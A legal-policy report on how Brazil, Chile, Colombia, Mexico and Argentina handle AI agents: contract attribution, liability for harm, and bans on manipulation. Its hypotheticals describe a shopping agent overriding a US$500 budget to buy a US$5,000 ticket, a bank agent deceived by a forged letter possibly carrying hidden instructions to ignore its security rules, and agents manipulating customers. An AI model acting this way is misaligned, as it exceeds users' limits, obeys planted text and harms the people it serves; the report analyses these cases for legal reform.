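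Legislators could combine the two approaches by keeping the broad definition of an AI system and attaching these duties to specific abilities, such as making payments or entering other people's computers without approval for each step. A company could not avoid the rule by renaming its product, and a chatbot that only answers questions would be unaffected. The duties should not depend on the high-risk list, because it would probably omit both the shopping agent and the agent in the Medicare case.

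Brazil might be able to do part of this without amending its bill. Article 17 creates a duty to guarantee the security of AI systems at every level of risk and leaves the details to regulation. Regulators could use it to require permission limits and logs for agents that handle money. A company might object that a regulation cannot create duties that Congress never mentioned. That objection would be stronger against a general system of agent identifiers than against a security measure such as a spending limit. The Chamber has not yet voted on the bill, so deputies could settle the matter by adding a short article.

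## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract?

An AI agent that buys something on a website cannot itself owe the money. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Argentina, only human beings and legal persons such as companies can own property, owe debts or go to court, and software is neither. A contract with the agent alone would bind nobody on the agent's side. Even Argentina's bill on automated companies would give legal personality to the company, not to the software that runs it.

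The law has to attribute an AI agent's acts to someone, usually the person or company using it. Attribution determines only whose act it was, so the user may still be able to get out of the contract, for example because of a mistake or a consumer's right to withdraw.

### Rules for machines that send messages

Colombia has had an attribution rule since 1999, when automated contracting mostly meant company computers exchanging standard orders. Article 16 of Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 527 de 1999* attributes an electronic message to a person if that person sent it, if someone authorised to act for them sent it, or if it came from an information system that they, or someone on their behalf, had programmed to operate automatically.

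This works for a supermarket whose stock system orders 200 boxes of milk whenever fewer than 50 remain. It works less well for a shopping agent, because the company running the agent programmed it for all its customers, and the shopper only typed an instruction. A seller could argue that the company programmed the agent on the shopper's behalf, or that giving an agent a goal and a budget is a way of programming it. A court would probably accept one of these arguments, because otherwise the contract would have no buyer.

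The seller could also rely on Article 17, which presumes that a message came from the sender if it results from the acts of a person whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's method of identification. Although the agent is not a person, the company running it is. If the shopper gave that company her password, the seller could invoke the presumption, and she would have to rebut it.

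Article 90 of Mexico's Commercial Code also covers systems that operate automatically, but it creates only a presumption that a message came from the sender. The same presumption applies to messages sent with the sender's passwords or other means of identification. A shopping agent normally logs in with the shopper's details, so a Mexican seller would not need to argue about who programmed the agent.

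Both countries then let the recipient assume that the message is what the sender meant to send. Under article 18 of the Colombian law, the recipient can't assume this if they knew, or would have known with due care, that the *transmission* had introduced an error. Article 95 of the Mexican code, as published by Mexico's Cámara de Diputados, repeats this exception almost word for word. The exception covers an order for 10 boxes that arrives as an order for 100, but not an agent's choice of the wrong product, because that order arrives exactly as the agent sent it.

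The rules on duplicates are more useful for agents. When an agent gets no reply and resends an order, the seller cannot treat the repeat as a second purchase if due care would have revealed the duplicate.

### Argentina, Chile and Brazil

Chile's 2002 law on electronic documents gives electronically signed contracts the same validity as paper ones, but has no rule for attributing automated messages to a person or company. If software signs a document with an "application certificate", Argentina's digital-signature law presumes that the document comes from the certificate's holder. Shopping agents rarely sign anything this way.

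Brazil has no comparable statute, so its courts would apply the Civil Code's general rules on consent, good faith and mistake. They would probably reach the same result as in Colombia. The owner of a vending machine is likewise the seller, even without knowing about each sale.

Bill 4/2025, a reform of Brazil's Civil Code, would add a book on digital law. The book has 89 articles in nine chapters, covering subjects including AI, electronic signatures and the making of contracts, according to the IAB's *O Livro de Direito Digital na reforma do Codigo Civil* (2026). The IAB, a lawyers' institute, objects that Brazil already has established legislation protecting rights online. Sêco and Divino, in *Admirável Novo Livro de Direito Civil Digital*, argue that the new book would weaken the code's technical quality and structure.

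The jurists' draft behind the bill has rules on smart contracts, programs that carry out contractual obligations automatically. Suppliers would have to make it possible to stop these programs safely. But a smart contract usually carries out terms that people have already agreed to, whereas a shopping agent looks for terms and accepts them, so rules on smart contracts would not settle whether the shopper has to pay.

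The reform is also unlikely to pass soon. Because the Senate is handling it as a code, legislators cannot use the urgent procedure and both chambers must vote on it in full session, according to the law firm TozziniFreire. A temporary committee discussed digital law and AI at a hearing on 4 December 2025 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025) and was still holding hearings on property and business law on 7 May 2026, according to the Senado Federal record of the bill.

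### The UN's model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes that countries can adopt with or without changes. In July 2024 it adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it later published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, and expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, whose output is hard to predict. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

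Article 7 attributes a system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. This avoids the difficulty with Colombia's wording, because it doesn't matter who programmed the system. UNCITRAL explains that its earlier texts assumed the parties ran their own systems, whereas many now use systems that belong to someone else.

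Identifying the user can take some judgment. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its limits, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is usual in the trade. The company that provides a shopping agent controls the software, but the shopper sets the task and receives the goods, so she is normally the buyer. If the company bought the goods in its own name and resold them to her at a markup, it would look like the buyer.

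Article 8, which is optional, concerns unexpected actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected it
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

The drafters made this article optional because some thought existing law was enough and that a special rule might disturb national contract law. It is also unusual for UNCITRAL, which generally wants the same contract law to apply whether people use paper, email or software.

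No country in the region appears to be adopting the model law, which has no column in the status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September. The table lists Colombia and Mexico, but not Argentina, Brazil or Chile, as having enacted the 1996 model law on electronic commerce, the source of the Colombian and Mexican attribution rules. Colombia and Mexico could therefore adopt the new rules most easily, by adding them to their existing statutes as the guide suggests.

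Legislators may also prefer to wait, since in May 2026 the commission's secretariat outlined a single text that would merge six e-commerce instruments, including this one. In the same note, UNCITRAL (2026) admitted that countries' uptake of these instruments "remains uneven".

### A US$5,000 ticket

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent to get her to her sister's wedding in three weeks for up to US$500. The economy seats sell out while the agent compares fares. The agent gives more weight to arriving on time than to the budget, and uses her card to buy a non-refundable business-class ticket for US$5,000. The airline's website receives an ordinary order with valid card details.

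She is probably bound by the purchase. In Colombia the airline could rely on article 16 or 17, and in Brazil on general contract law. Article 7 of the model law would clearly lead to the same result. The US$500 limit doesn't change this, because the airline never saw it.

The shopper would have more protection if a human assistant had made the purchase. In both countries, people are generally not bound by a representative who exceeds the authority they gave, unless they made that authority look wider than it was or later accept the deal. The representative may be liable to the seller instead. An AI agent cannot be liable, so the same rule would leave the airline with no one to claim payment from. That is a reason to hold the shopper to the purchase, despite the weaker protection this gives her.

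The shopper might argue that the purchase was a mistake. Brazil's Civil Code lets a party annul a contract for a substantial mistake that a person of normal diligence could have noticed, and Brazilian lawyers usually take that person to be the other party. Article 141 applies the same test when an intermediate means of communication transmits someone's will wrongly. She could compare her agent to a telegraph office that turned "500" into "5,000". The comparison is imperfect because the agent composed a new message rather than garbling hers. A bigger obstacle is that the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake, since people buy US$5,000 tickets every day.

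Colombia's code is narrower. A mistake counts if it concerns the type of contract, the identity of the thing sold, or its substance or essential quality. A mistake about any other quality counts only if that quality was the party's main reason for contracting and the other side knew this. The code doesn't list price among these grounds. The shopper would have to argue that a business-class seat is essentially different from the seat she wanted, and the airline would answer that the seats are essentially the same because both would get her to the wedding.

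The outcome can depend on what the seller knows. Suppose the agent instead deals with a travel agency by chat, and writes that its customer can spend no more than US$500. An hour later it accepts the US$5,000 ticket. The agency has good reason to suspect a mistake, so the shopper's case in Brazil becomes much stronger. Under article 8 of the model law, the agency probably could not rely on the purchase. The shopper would still have to show that she could not reasonably have expected the purchase, which would be difficult if she had chosen a setting called "flexible budget". A digital credential that stated her limit, like those South and colleagues proposed for AI agents, would give every seller the same warning.

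In 2020, Brazil's STJ ruled that travel companies did not have to honour an extremely low price for flights to Amsterdam caused by a computer error, because the error was obvious and they had quickly told the buyers. The shopper could ask for the same treatment, but her error would have to be just as obvious to the seller.

Consumer law may offer the shopper an easier way to cancel, because she would not have to prove a mistake or what anyone knew. Brazil's consumer code gives buyers seven days to withdraw from a purchase made away from business premises, with a full refund. But the civil aviation agency's rules allow only 24 hours for air tickets, and only if the flight is at least seven days away. Courts have disagreed about which period applies to tickets bought online. If the shopper notices the purchase after three days, she gets back US$5,000 under the consumer code and possibly nothing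 under the aviation rules.

She could also cite article 740 of Brazil's Civil Code, which lets passengers cancel while the carrier still has time to resell the seat. The carrier may keep up to 5%, so she would recover at least US$4,750. The airline would reply that the aviation rules let it sell non-refundable fares.

In Colombia, consumers generally have five business days to withdraw from a distance purchase. Aviation rules also let air passengers withdraw within 48 hours, whatever the fare conditions, if a domestic flight is at least eight days away or an international one at least 15. The wedding is three weeks off, so the shopper would qualify if she acted in time, and the airline could keep only a limited fee. Colombian consumers can also have a card payment reversed if they did not request the transaction. The airline would say that she did request it, through her agent, so this remedy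 depends on whether the agent's request is attributed to her.

Most of these remedies depend on the shopper noticing the purchase quickly, and she may not look at her account for a week. An automatic alert from her bank might help more than a longer withdrawal period. If she has to pay the airline, she could still try to recover the extra US$4,500 from the company that runs the agent, as compensation for harm.

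### Agents that choose their own means

The older attribution rules make sense because a predictable program carries out a choice its user has already made. The supermarket decided in advance when to order milk and how much, so each order reflects its will even if every employee is asleep. The shopper, by contrast, chose a goal, and the agent pursued it in a way she had ruled out. The UNCITRAL guide acknowledges that AI has revived the debate about whether the output of unpredictable systems can express their users' will.

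The model law avoids this question when it attributes an action. It treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. Its drafters avoided the word "decision" for what these systems produce, although data-protection laws use it freely. On this view, the shopper used the tool for her own benefit and could limit what it did, while the airline could not see her instructions. If users could disown every surprising purchase, sellers might refuse to deal with agents.

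This reasoning is convincing for businesses that can test the software they use. It is weaker for consumers, who can hardly inspect an agent before letting it use their card. The company that runs the agent could prevent the problem most cheaply, by setting a spending limit that the agent cannot override. But since the airline has done nothing wrong, this is mainly an argument for making that company compensate the shopper.

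Knowledge is harder to establish when the seller also uses an agent, because there may be no human on either side who knows about the deal. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it was deployed, but left the matter to judges.

Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*. After a technical failure, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the sales. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and refused to treat the contracts as void for mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The majority's approach works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but the programmer of an AI agent knows very little about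 any particular deal. The dissenting judge's test therefore seems more workable for agents, though neither approach binds a Latin American court.

Businesses can settle some of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of terms for this purpose, written for the European Law Institute. The institute adopted separate model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

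However, contract terms could leave a consumer worse off. Article 8 of the model law applies "unless otherwise agreed", so an airline could write into its standard conditions that customers must pay for whatever their agents buy. The customer would then need to show that this condition was unfair under consumer law. A country that adopts article 8 could avoid the problem by barring businesses from excluding it in consumer contracts.

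## Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm?

The shopper whose agent bought a US$5,000 ticket may have to pay the airline and then try to recover the extra US$4,500 from the company that runs the agent. What she must prove depends on the type of liability. Consumer law in Brazil and Argentina often makes businesses pay even if they were careful, while Chilean law usually makes them pay only if they were careless. Brazil's AI bill once had its own liability rules, but senators replaced most of them with references to existing law.

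### Fault, strict liability and the burden of proof

Under *fault liability*, a claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant must still prove harm and causation, and often that a product was defective or an activity risky.

Suppose a bank tests its loan agent on 10,000 forged documents and the agent detects 9,990 of them. Later, the agent accepts a forged document and misdirects a payment. A court might decide, based on the test results, that the bank had taken reasonable care. The customer would then bear the loss under fault liability, while the bank would bear it under strict liability.

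Reversing the burden of proof helps claimants less than strict liability does. The bank still doesn't have to pay if it was careful, but it has to prove that it was. Lawyers call this presumed fault. The reversal matters most when evidence is missing or unclear, because the side with the burden of proof then loses.

### Why autonomy makes proof harder

Because nobody at the bank decided to pay a forger, the customer has to fault an earlier choice, such as letting the agent accept new account details by email. The bank can reply that it could not have foreseen this particular mistake. The records that might settle the matter belong to the bank and the agent's developer.

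Causation is also difficult, according to *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026), because the classic legal theories assume a fixed chain of events and cannot deal with the partly random output of generative models. With such a model, the same document could lead to a correct payment on one run and a wrong one on the next. Mulholland's claim seems too strong for a bank transfer, because a log can show that the agent sent the money, and courts already handle probabilities when they decide whether a medicine caused an illness. It is harder to show whose choices made the error likely: the bank's, the developer's, or those of the company that supplied the underlying model.

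Cases where a person acts after talking to a chatbot are harder still. Mulholland discusses the case of parents who sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their teenage son's suicide. They claimed both negligence and strict liability for a defective product, so they could still win if a court rejected one claim.

Mulholland prefers to presume causation if the defendant created a risk and the harm is typical of that risk. Statistics could support the presumption. For example, if agents that accept new account details by email misdirected 20 payments in 100,000, and agents whose operators first phone the recipient misdirected one in 100,000, a phone call would prevent 95% of these errors. A court could then infer that the missing call probably caused the claimant's loss. But claimants would need to obtain such figures, and companies have little reason to publish them.

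Neither this presumption nor strict liability helps people who don't know they have suffered harm. Mulholland gives the example of a credit system that systematically refuses loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. Each refusal may look ordinary, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of cases.

### How Brazil's liability rules changed

Brazilian legislators first considered making the supervisor of an AI system liable for the harm it caused, in a 2019 bill by Senator Styvenson Valentim. The bill would also have allowed AI only as an aid to human decisions, according to Gomes's *Parecer* (2024). If "supervisor" meant the person watching the software, a bank clerk might have had to compensate a customer for the software's mistake.

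Another bill, from 2020, made fault liability the default. In October 2021 a group of jurists objected in an open letter to the Senate. They warned that victims would find it practically impossible to prove that the companies that develop and operate an AI system were at fault.

The 2023 draft of the current bill (Senado Federal, *PL 2338/2023*, 2023) was much more favourable to victims than the text the Senate passed in December 2024. The table compares the two.

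| Question | 2023 draft, arts. 27–29 | Senate text, arts. 35–39 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk or prohibited systems | Strict liability | Civil Code and special laws |
| Other systems | Presumed fault | Civil Code and special laws |
| Harm to consumers | Consumer Code | Consumer Code |
| The system's autonomy | Companies must pay whatever its degree | Courts consider it when choosing the type of liability |
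| Burden of proof | On the company, for systems below high risk | On the company, if the victim is at a disadvantage or the system's workings make proof excessively burdensome |

Under the draft, companies would not have to pay if they proved that they had not released, used or profited from the system. They could also avoid liability by proving that the victim, a third party or an outside event was the only cause of the harm. A bank whose agent failed to check a forged document could hardly claim that the forger was the only cause.

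Several groups wanted stricter rules. In April 2024, Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, and other cultural organisations asked senators to make developers strictly liable and always place the burden of proof on them. In May, the consumer group Idec (2024) criticised a version of the bill that reserved strict liability for high-risk systems. The Consumer Code already imposes strict liability in every consumer relationship, so Idec feared that a narrower AI rule would weaken consumer protection.

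The final text removes that danger by leaving the Consumer Code in force. Porto reproduces the final text's five liability articles in *Direito Digital*. Article 38 keeps companies liable for harm they cause while testing a system in a regulatory sandbox, and article 39 preserves liability rules in other laws.

Article 36 is less clear about how autonomy affects liability. It requires courts applying the Civil Code to consider a system's level of autonomy and risk, and which companies are involved, but does not explain how autonomy should change the result. A victim would argue that an agent able to send money without approval is riskier than a system that calculates credit scores, so strict liability should apply. A bank might argue that it had less control over a highly autonomous agent and so was less at fault. The victim's reading fits the text better, because the article lists autonomy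 together with the degree of risk. Restoring the 2023 draft's statement that companies must pay regardless of autonomy would resolve the ambiguity.

### Was Brazil right to rely on general law?

Consumers lose little from the change. The Consumer Code makes suppliers strictly and jointly liable for harm from defective products and services, and Idec counts software developers as suppliers. *Inteligência artificial (IA) e danos ao consumidor* (Bessa and Nunes, 2023) discusses harm from both products and services that use AI. The distinction between products and services matters less in Brazil than in some countries, because the code imposes strict liability for both.

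Other victims may also have a strong claim under Article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability on anyone whose normal activity inherently creates a risk to other people's rights. Mulholland quotes the civil-law scholars Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who think new technology usually doesn't need new liability rules.

General law also avoids tying compensation to the high-risk list. Under the 2023 draft's rules, removing lending from the list would have changed a bank's liability to a business customer from strict liability to presumed fault, even if the loan agent and the harm were the same.

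Mulholland nevertheless calls the change a step backwards. Judges would have to develop standards case by case, which could produce contradictory rulings and favour large companies that can afford long lawsuits. Mulholland also argues that the old rules gave companies a reason to assess risks and document their decisions before harm occurred, and suspects that removing them serves companies opposed to stricter liability.

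The concern about contradictory rulings is convincing because article 36 gives judges little direction. The argument about prevention is weaker. Strict liability encourages companies to reduce harm but gives them less reason to document their care than presumed fault does, because a careful company still has to pay. The Senate text also keeps impact assessments for high-risk systems. Mulholland contrasts Brazil's bill with the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, but the bill still does the same, and the EU act doesn't specify who compensates victims.

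People outside consumer relationships lose the most under the Senate text. For example, if an employer's software unlawfully discriminated against a job applicant, the 2023 draft would have made the employer strictly liable, because hiring is on the high-risk list. Under the Senate text, the applicant would have to persuade a judge that article 927 or a special law imposes strict liability.

But the 2023 draft could have left victims worse off by making each company behind a high-risk system liable only for its share of the harm. If a court blamed a bank for 60% of a US$20,000 loss and a bankrupt developer for 40%, a business customer would get only US$12,000. Under joint liability, the customer could claim the full sum from the bank, which would then have to pursue the developer for its share.

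Victims gain most from article 37, on the burden of proof. If either condition in the article applies, a judge *shall* reverse the burden (*inverterá*), whereas under Brazil's data-protection law a judge *may* do so (*poderá inverter*). Mulholland describes the reversal in article 37 as a possibility, but the wording makes it mandatory. The article also refers to all the requirements of civil liability, so it could make a company disprove causation as well as fault. Mulholland is right, though, that it doesn't explain when proof becomes "excessively burdensome".

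A São Paulo case described by Mulholland shows how courts handle claims without such an article. A professional announcer claimed that a shopping-centre advertisement had used his voice without permission. The trial court dismissed the claim because it reasoned that the defendant could not be liable if AI had generated the voice. On 31 October 2024, the appeal court annulled that judgment and ordered experts to compare the voices. Mulholland sees the case as evidence that current law is inadequate. The case also shows that, under general law, a court can reject the use of AI as an excuse, but the announcer still faced a second round of litigation and an expert examination.

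The separate reform of Brazil's Civil Code would not settle whether victims must prove fault to be compensated. According to Porto, the reform's AI chapter lists civil liability for full compensation among the principles for developing AI, but this principle concerns how much a victim should receive.

### What Chile, Colombia and Mexico would add

Chile's 2024 bill bases liability for harm from AI on fault. Articles 28 and 29 cover the lawsuits. The bill's term "operator" includes developers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so a victim would have several possible defendants. The victim would still have to prove carelessness.

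*Problemas para la puesta en práctica del régimen de responsabilidad civil* (Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern, 2025) examines whether these articles are compatible with Chile's Civil Code, which would fill any gaps. The code can be more favorable to victims. Under article 1547, a company that breaks a contract must prove that it took due care, so a bank's customer might do better to sue for breach of contract than to use an action created specifically for AI.

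The bill seems stricter about experiments. According to Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024), companies testing AI in a sandbox would be liable for any harm to third parties. But the rule's stated purpose is to ensure sufficient diligence, which suggests that companies would be liable only if they were at fault. A company could therefore dispute whether it must pay for an accident it could not reasonably have prevented.

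If the government's replacement text leaves compensation to other laws, as it does with penalties, victims would rely on the Civil Code and consumer law. Amunátegui and colleagues propose presuming that certified companies took due care, which would make the customer prove carelessness. Article 37 of Brazil's bill could instead make the company disprove it. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a developer designed an agent well, but weak evidence that a bank connected it sensibly to its payment system.

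Colombia's lapsed Bill 43 might have helped victims indirectly, because a bank that skipped a required impact assessment would have found it harder to claim it had been careful. In Mexico, a constitutional amendment that only gave Congress power over AI would leave compensation to a later law.

### The general law in each country

If no AI bill passes, courts in all five countries can still order compensation. The table leaves out special laws on payments and data.

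| Country | Civil Code | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Fault, but strict liability for activities that are risky by nature | Strict and joint liability for defective products and services |
| Chile | Fault; in contract cases the defendant must prove due care | A business breaks the law if its *negligence* harms a consumer |
| Argentina | Strict liability for harm from risky things and activities | Strict and joint liability across the supply chain |
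| Colombia | Fault, but special rules for dangerous activities | Joint liability of producers and sellers if defective products cause injury or damage other property |
| Mexico | Fault, but strict liability for dangerous devices | Refunds and compensation for faulty goods and services; banking has separate rules |

Argentina's rules are the easiest to apply to AI agents. Article 1757 of its Civil and Commercial Code imposes strict liability for activities that are risky because of their nature, the means used or the circumstances. Neither official authorisation nor having taken preventive measures is a defence. Under article 1758, anyone who carries out the activity, uses it or profits from it is liable.

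The same articles cover harm from risky "things", but the code defines things as material objects, so software alone may not qualify. This probably matters little, because a court can still treat an agent's unsupervised money transfers as a risky activity. A bank would argue that its agent makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, but no settled rule determines whether a court should judge the activity by how often it goes wrong or by how much harm it can do.

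In Colombia, the Supreme Court has developed the doctrine of dangerous activities from article 2356 of the Civil Code. A victim doesn't have to prove fault, and the defendant normally avoids liability only by proving an outside cause, such as a natural disaster or the victim's own conduct. Judges have disagreed about whether this is strict liability or a presumption of fault. The doctrine usually covers physical activities, such as driving and construction, so it fits a delivery robot better than a loan agent. A separate line of cases is more useful for banks. In December 2016, the Supreme Court treated electronic fraud as a risk of the banking business and held a bank liable for it.

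Mexico's article on dangerous devices has a similar limit. It covers devices that are dangerous because of their speed, explosiveness, flammability, electric current or "analogous causes". Although the list includes speed, the drafters were plainly thinking of machines that can injure people, not an agent that makes a thousand payments a minute. A bank customer would do better to rely on the Mexican Supreme Court's rule that when a customer challenges an electronic transfer, the bank must prove it followed the required security procedures.

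### Europe's two directives and California's AB 316

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement.

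EU member states must adopt the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products released after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, and courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. Brazil's article 37 does not expressly require the victim to show that likelihood.

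The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, such as a misdirected transfer or an overpriced plane ticket. Brazilian and Argentine consumer law is therefore more useful to the shopper and the bank's customer.

California took a narrower approach. Its governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

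Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a simple but powerful guardrail in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Labour unions supported it, while the business group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The bill's effect is probably modest. A bank could not blame its agent, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. Victims would still have to prove fault whenever California law already requires it.

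A similar sentence would still be useful in Brazil, where article 36 makes autonomy relevant without explaining why. It would stop companies from arguing that they should pay less because they gave an agent more autonomy.

### The US$20,000 transfer

Suppose a customer borrows US$20,000 to buy a car and asks the bank to pay the dealer directly. A fraudster sends the bank's AI agent a forged letter from the dealer with new account details. The agent treats the letter as genuine, a bank clerk approves the payment in five seconds, and the fraudster withdraws the money. The dealer won't hand over the car, and the bank demands loan repayments from the customer.

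The customer should sue the bank, because it promised to make the payment, chose the agent and can afford to compensate her. The fraudster is also liable, but probably impossible to find. She might also be able to sue the bank that held the fraudster's account if it opened the account without proper identity checks.

In Brazil, the customer would very probably win. She must prove that she told the bank to pay the dealer, that the money went elsewhere and that she suffered a loss. Under article 14 of the Consumer Code, the bank is not liable if it proves that its service was not defective or that the customer or a third party was solely to blame. The bank probably could not avoid liability by blaming the forger, because Precedent 479 of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) makes banks strictly liable for third-party fraud that is part of the risk of banking. In September 2023, the court also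 held a bank liable for failing to detect transactions that were unusual for the customer.

The bank's best defence would be that the customer caused the fraud, for example by giving a stranger access to the emails in which she arranged the payment. Bill 2338 would change little in this case, since article 35 leaves the Consumer Code in place. The outcome is less certain if the borrower is a large company buying a fleet of cars, because it might not count as a consumer. The company would then have to argue under article 927 that using a payment agent is risky by nature.

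**Chile.** The customer would probably win, but with more difficulty. She could sue for breach of contract, and the bank would have to prove that it took due care. It could present its test results and the clerk's approval. The customer would answer that a careful bank phones the dealer before accepting new account details, and that a clerk cannot make that call in five seconds.

Chile's law on payment fraud might help her case. Banks must refund transactions that a customer did not authorise, unless a court finds that the customer acted dishonestly or with gross negligence. But the law mainly addresses fraud with stolen cards and passwords, and here the bank's own agent ordered the payment. Her claim fits the law better if the bank first put the loan into her account and the agent then transferred it from there. If the bank paid the supposed dealer directly, it could argue that no money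 left her account. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

In Argentina, the customer would probably win too. Article 40 of the consumer-protection law imposes strict liability for harm from a defective or risky service, and the bank can avoid liability only by proving an outside cause. The Civil and Commercial Code offers similar protection. It does not excuse a defendant for an event that is part of the activity's own risk, and forged payment instructions are a familiar risk for banks.

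Argentine courts have disagreed about who is liable for online fraud in which customers gave their passwords to criminals. This customer has a better case because the fraudster deceived the bank's agent rather than her. Whether courts would call the agent's work a risky activity is unsettled, but she may not need that argument if the service was plainly defective.

In each country the bank could then try to recover its loss from the agent's developer. If the forged letter contained only false account details, a human might have made the same mistake, and the developer could blame the bank for having no second check. If it contained hidden text instructing an AI system to ignore its security rules, the developer would find it harder to defend an agent that obeyed.

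The contract between the bank and the developer may decide how they split the loss. If the bank pays US$12,000 a year for the agent and the contract limits compensation to a year's fees, the bank would normally recover at most US$12,000 and bear the other US$8,000. The customer did not sign that contract, so the limit should not reduce her claim. In Brazil and Argentina, she could argue that the developer belongs to the supply chain and is jointly liable with the bank. In Chile, she would probably have to prove that the developer was careless.

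## Do the texts protect people from manipulation by AI?

The fraudster who diverted the US$20,000 car payment deceived the bank's agent. An agent can also deceive or wear down a customer until she agrees to a bad deal. Brazil's AI bill and Chile's 2024 bill would both ban some forms of manipulation, as the EU AI Act has done since February 2025. Many harmful conversations would not meet the conditions of these three bans, so existing consumer, child-protection and electoral rules often protect people better.

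Debates about manipulation tend to mix up four things. Subliminal or deceptive techniques get around a person's judgment, for example with a sound too faint to notice or an offer that falsely "expires tonight". Exploiting a vulnerability may involve no lie, as when a lender waits until customers lose their jobs and then offers them expensive credit. Ordinary persuasion gives people reasons, or appeals to feelings they can recognise and weigh, and the law mostly doesn't restrict it even when the advice is bad. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person, and it can wrong that person even if it persuades nobody.

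### What each ban requires

The bans combine up to four elements: a technique, an intent or effect, a change in behaviour, and harm. A regulator would have to establish every element a ban contains.

| Ban | Technique | Intent or effect | Change in behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, art. 5(1)(a) | "Subliminal", or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | "Objective, or the effect" | "Materially distorting" behaviour, so that people decide what they otherwise would not have | "Significant harm" to anyone, actual or reasonably likely |
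| EU AI Act, art. 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | "Objective, or the effect" | "Materially distorting" behaviour | Same |
| Brazil, art. 13, I(a) | None | Purpose (*com o propósito de*) | "Instigate or induce" behaviour | Harm to health, safety or other fundamental rights, of the person or others |
| Brazil, art. 13, I(b) | Exploiting "any" vulnerability | Purpose of exploiting it, with the "aim or effect" of inducing behaviour | "Induce" behaviour | Same |
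| Chile, 2024 bill, art. 6(a) | "Imperceptible" techniques | "Object or direct effect" | Inducing actions | Harm to the affected person's physical or mental health |
| Chile, 2024 bill, art. 6(b) | Exploiting vulnerability, including personality, age, capacity and social or economic situation | Object only | "Substantially" altering behaviour, or limiting the will | Harm to the person or others, "actual or potential" |

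The EU's preamble adds that regulators don't need to prove intent to harm, that harm can build up over time, and that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also consider systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which matters for AI agents because they generate their own wording.

Article 13 of the AI bill approved by Brazil's Senate doesn't mention subliminal techniques, though the 2023 draft did and Brasil de Fato listed them among the practices the approved bill bans. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede proposes deleting "with the purpose of" from the article. The coalition argues that a company's intention is subjective and hard to prove, and that the law should look at harmful effects instead. It points out that the same phrase governs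 the ban on systems for producing child sexual abuse material, so a tool that can produce such material might escape the ban if nobody designed it for that.

The criticism is sound, but deleting the phrase alone would make the ban in paragraph (a) far too wide. The ban names no technique, so only purpose distinguishes manipulation from a navigation app that sends a driver down a dangerous road. The coalition's rewrite avoids this by limiting the ban to "subliminal techniques", but that would exclude a chatbot that openly lies or makes a user feel guilty. The EU's wording works better because it includes deceptive techniques and requires either intent or effect.

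Article 13 also requires developers to take measures to prevent others from using their systems in the banned ways. A company that sells a loan agent to a bank therefore could not leave prevention entirely to the bank.

The two bans in Chile's 2024 bill have different gaps. The first applies whether a system is intended to change behaviour or only has that effect, but it covers only techniques that people can't perceive and only harm to health. It also exempts authorised therapeutic uses to which the person has expressly consented. The second includes financial harm and visible pressure, but applies only if the system is intended to change behaviour.

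Another paragraph also bans systems that are "harmful and/or" affect people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's. Read literally, the "and/or" would extend the ban to any harmful AI system, which can't be what the drafters meant. A court would probably limit the paragraph to personal or sexual harm.

In early November the bill still included a ban on harmful behavioural manipulation, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). The government's substitute amendment of 4 December probably drops it. Olmos and Rivera's summary does not mention the ban, and T13 reported that the science minister had objected to the European emphasis on prohibitions. A law without risk tiers could still list banned practices, so senators could restore this ban without the rest of the old bill.

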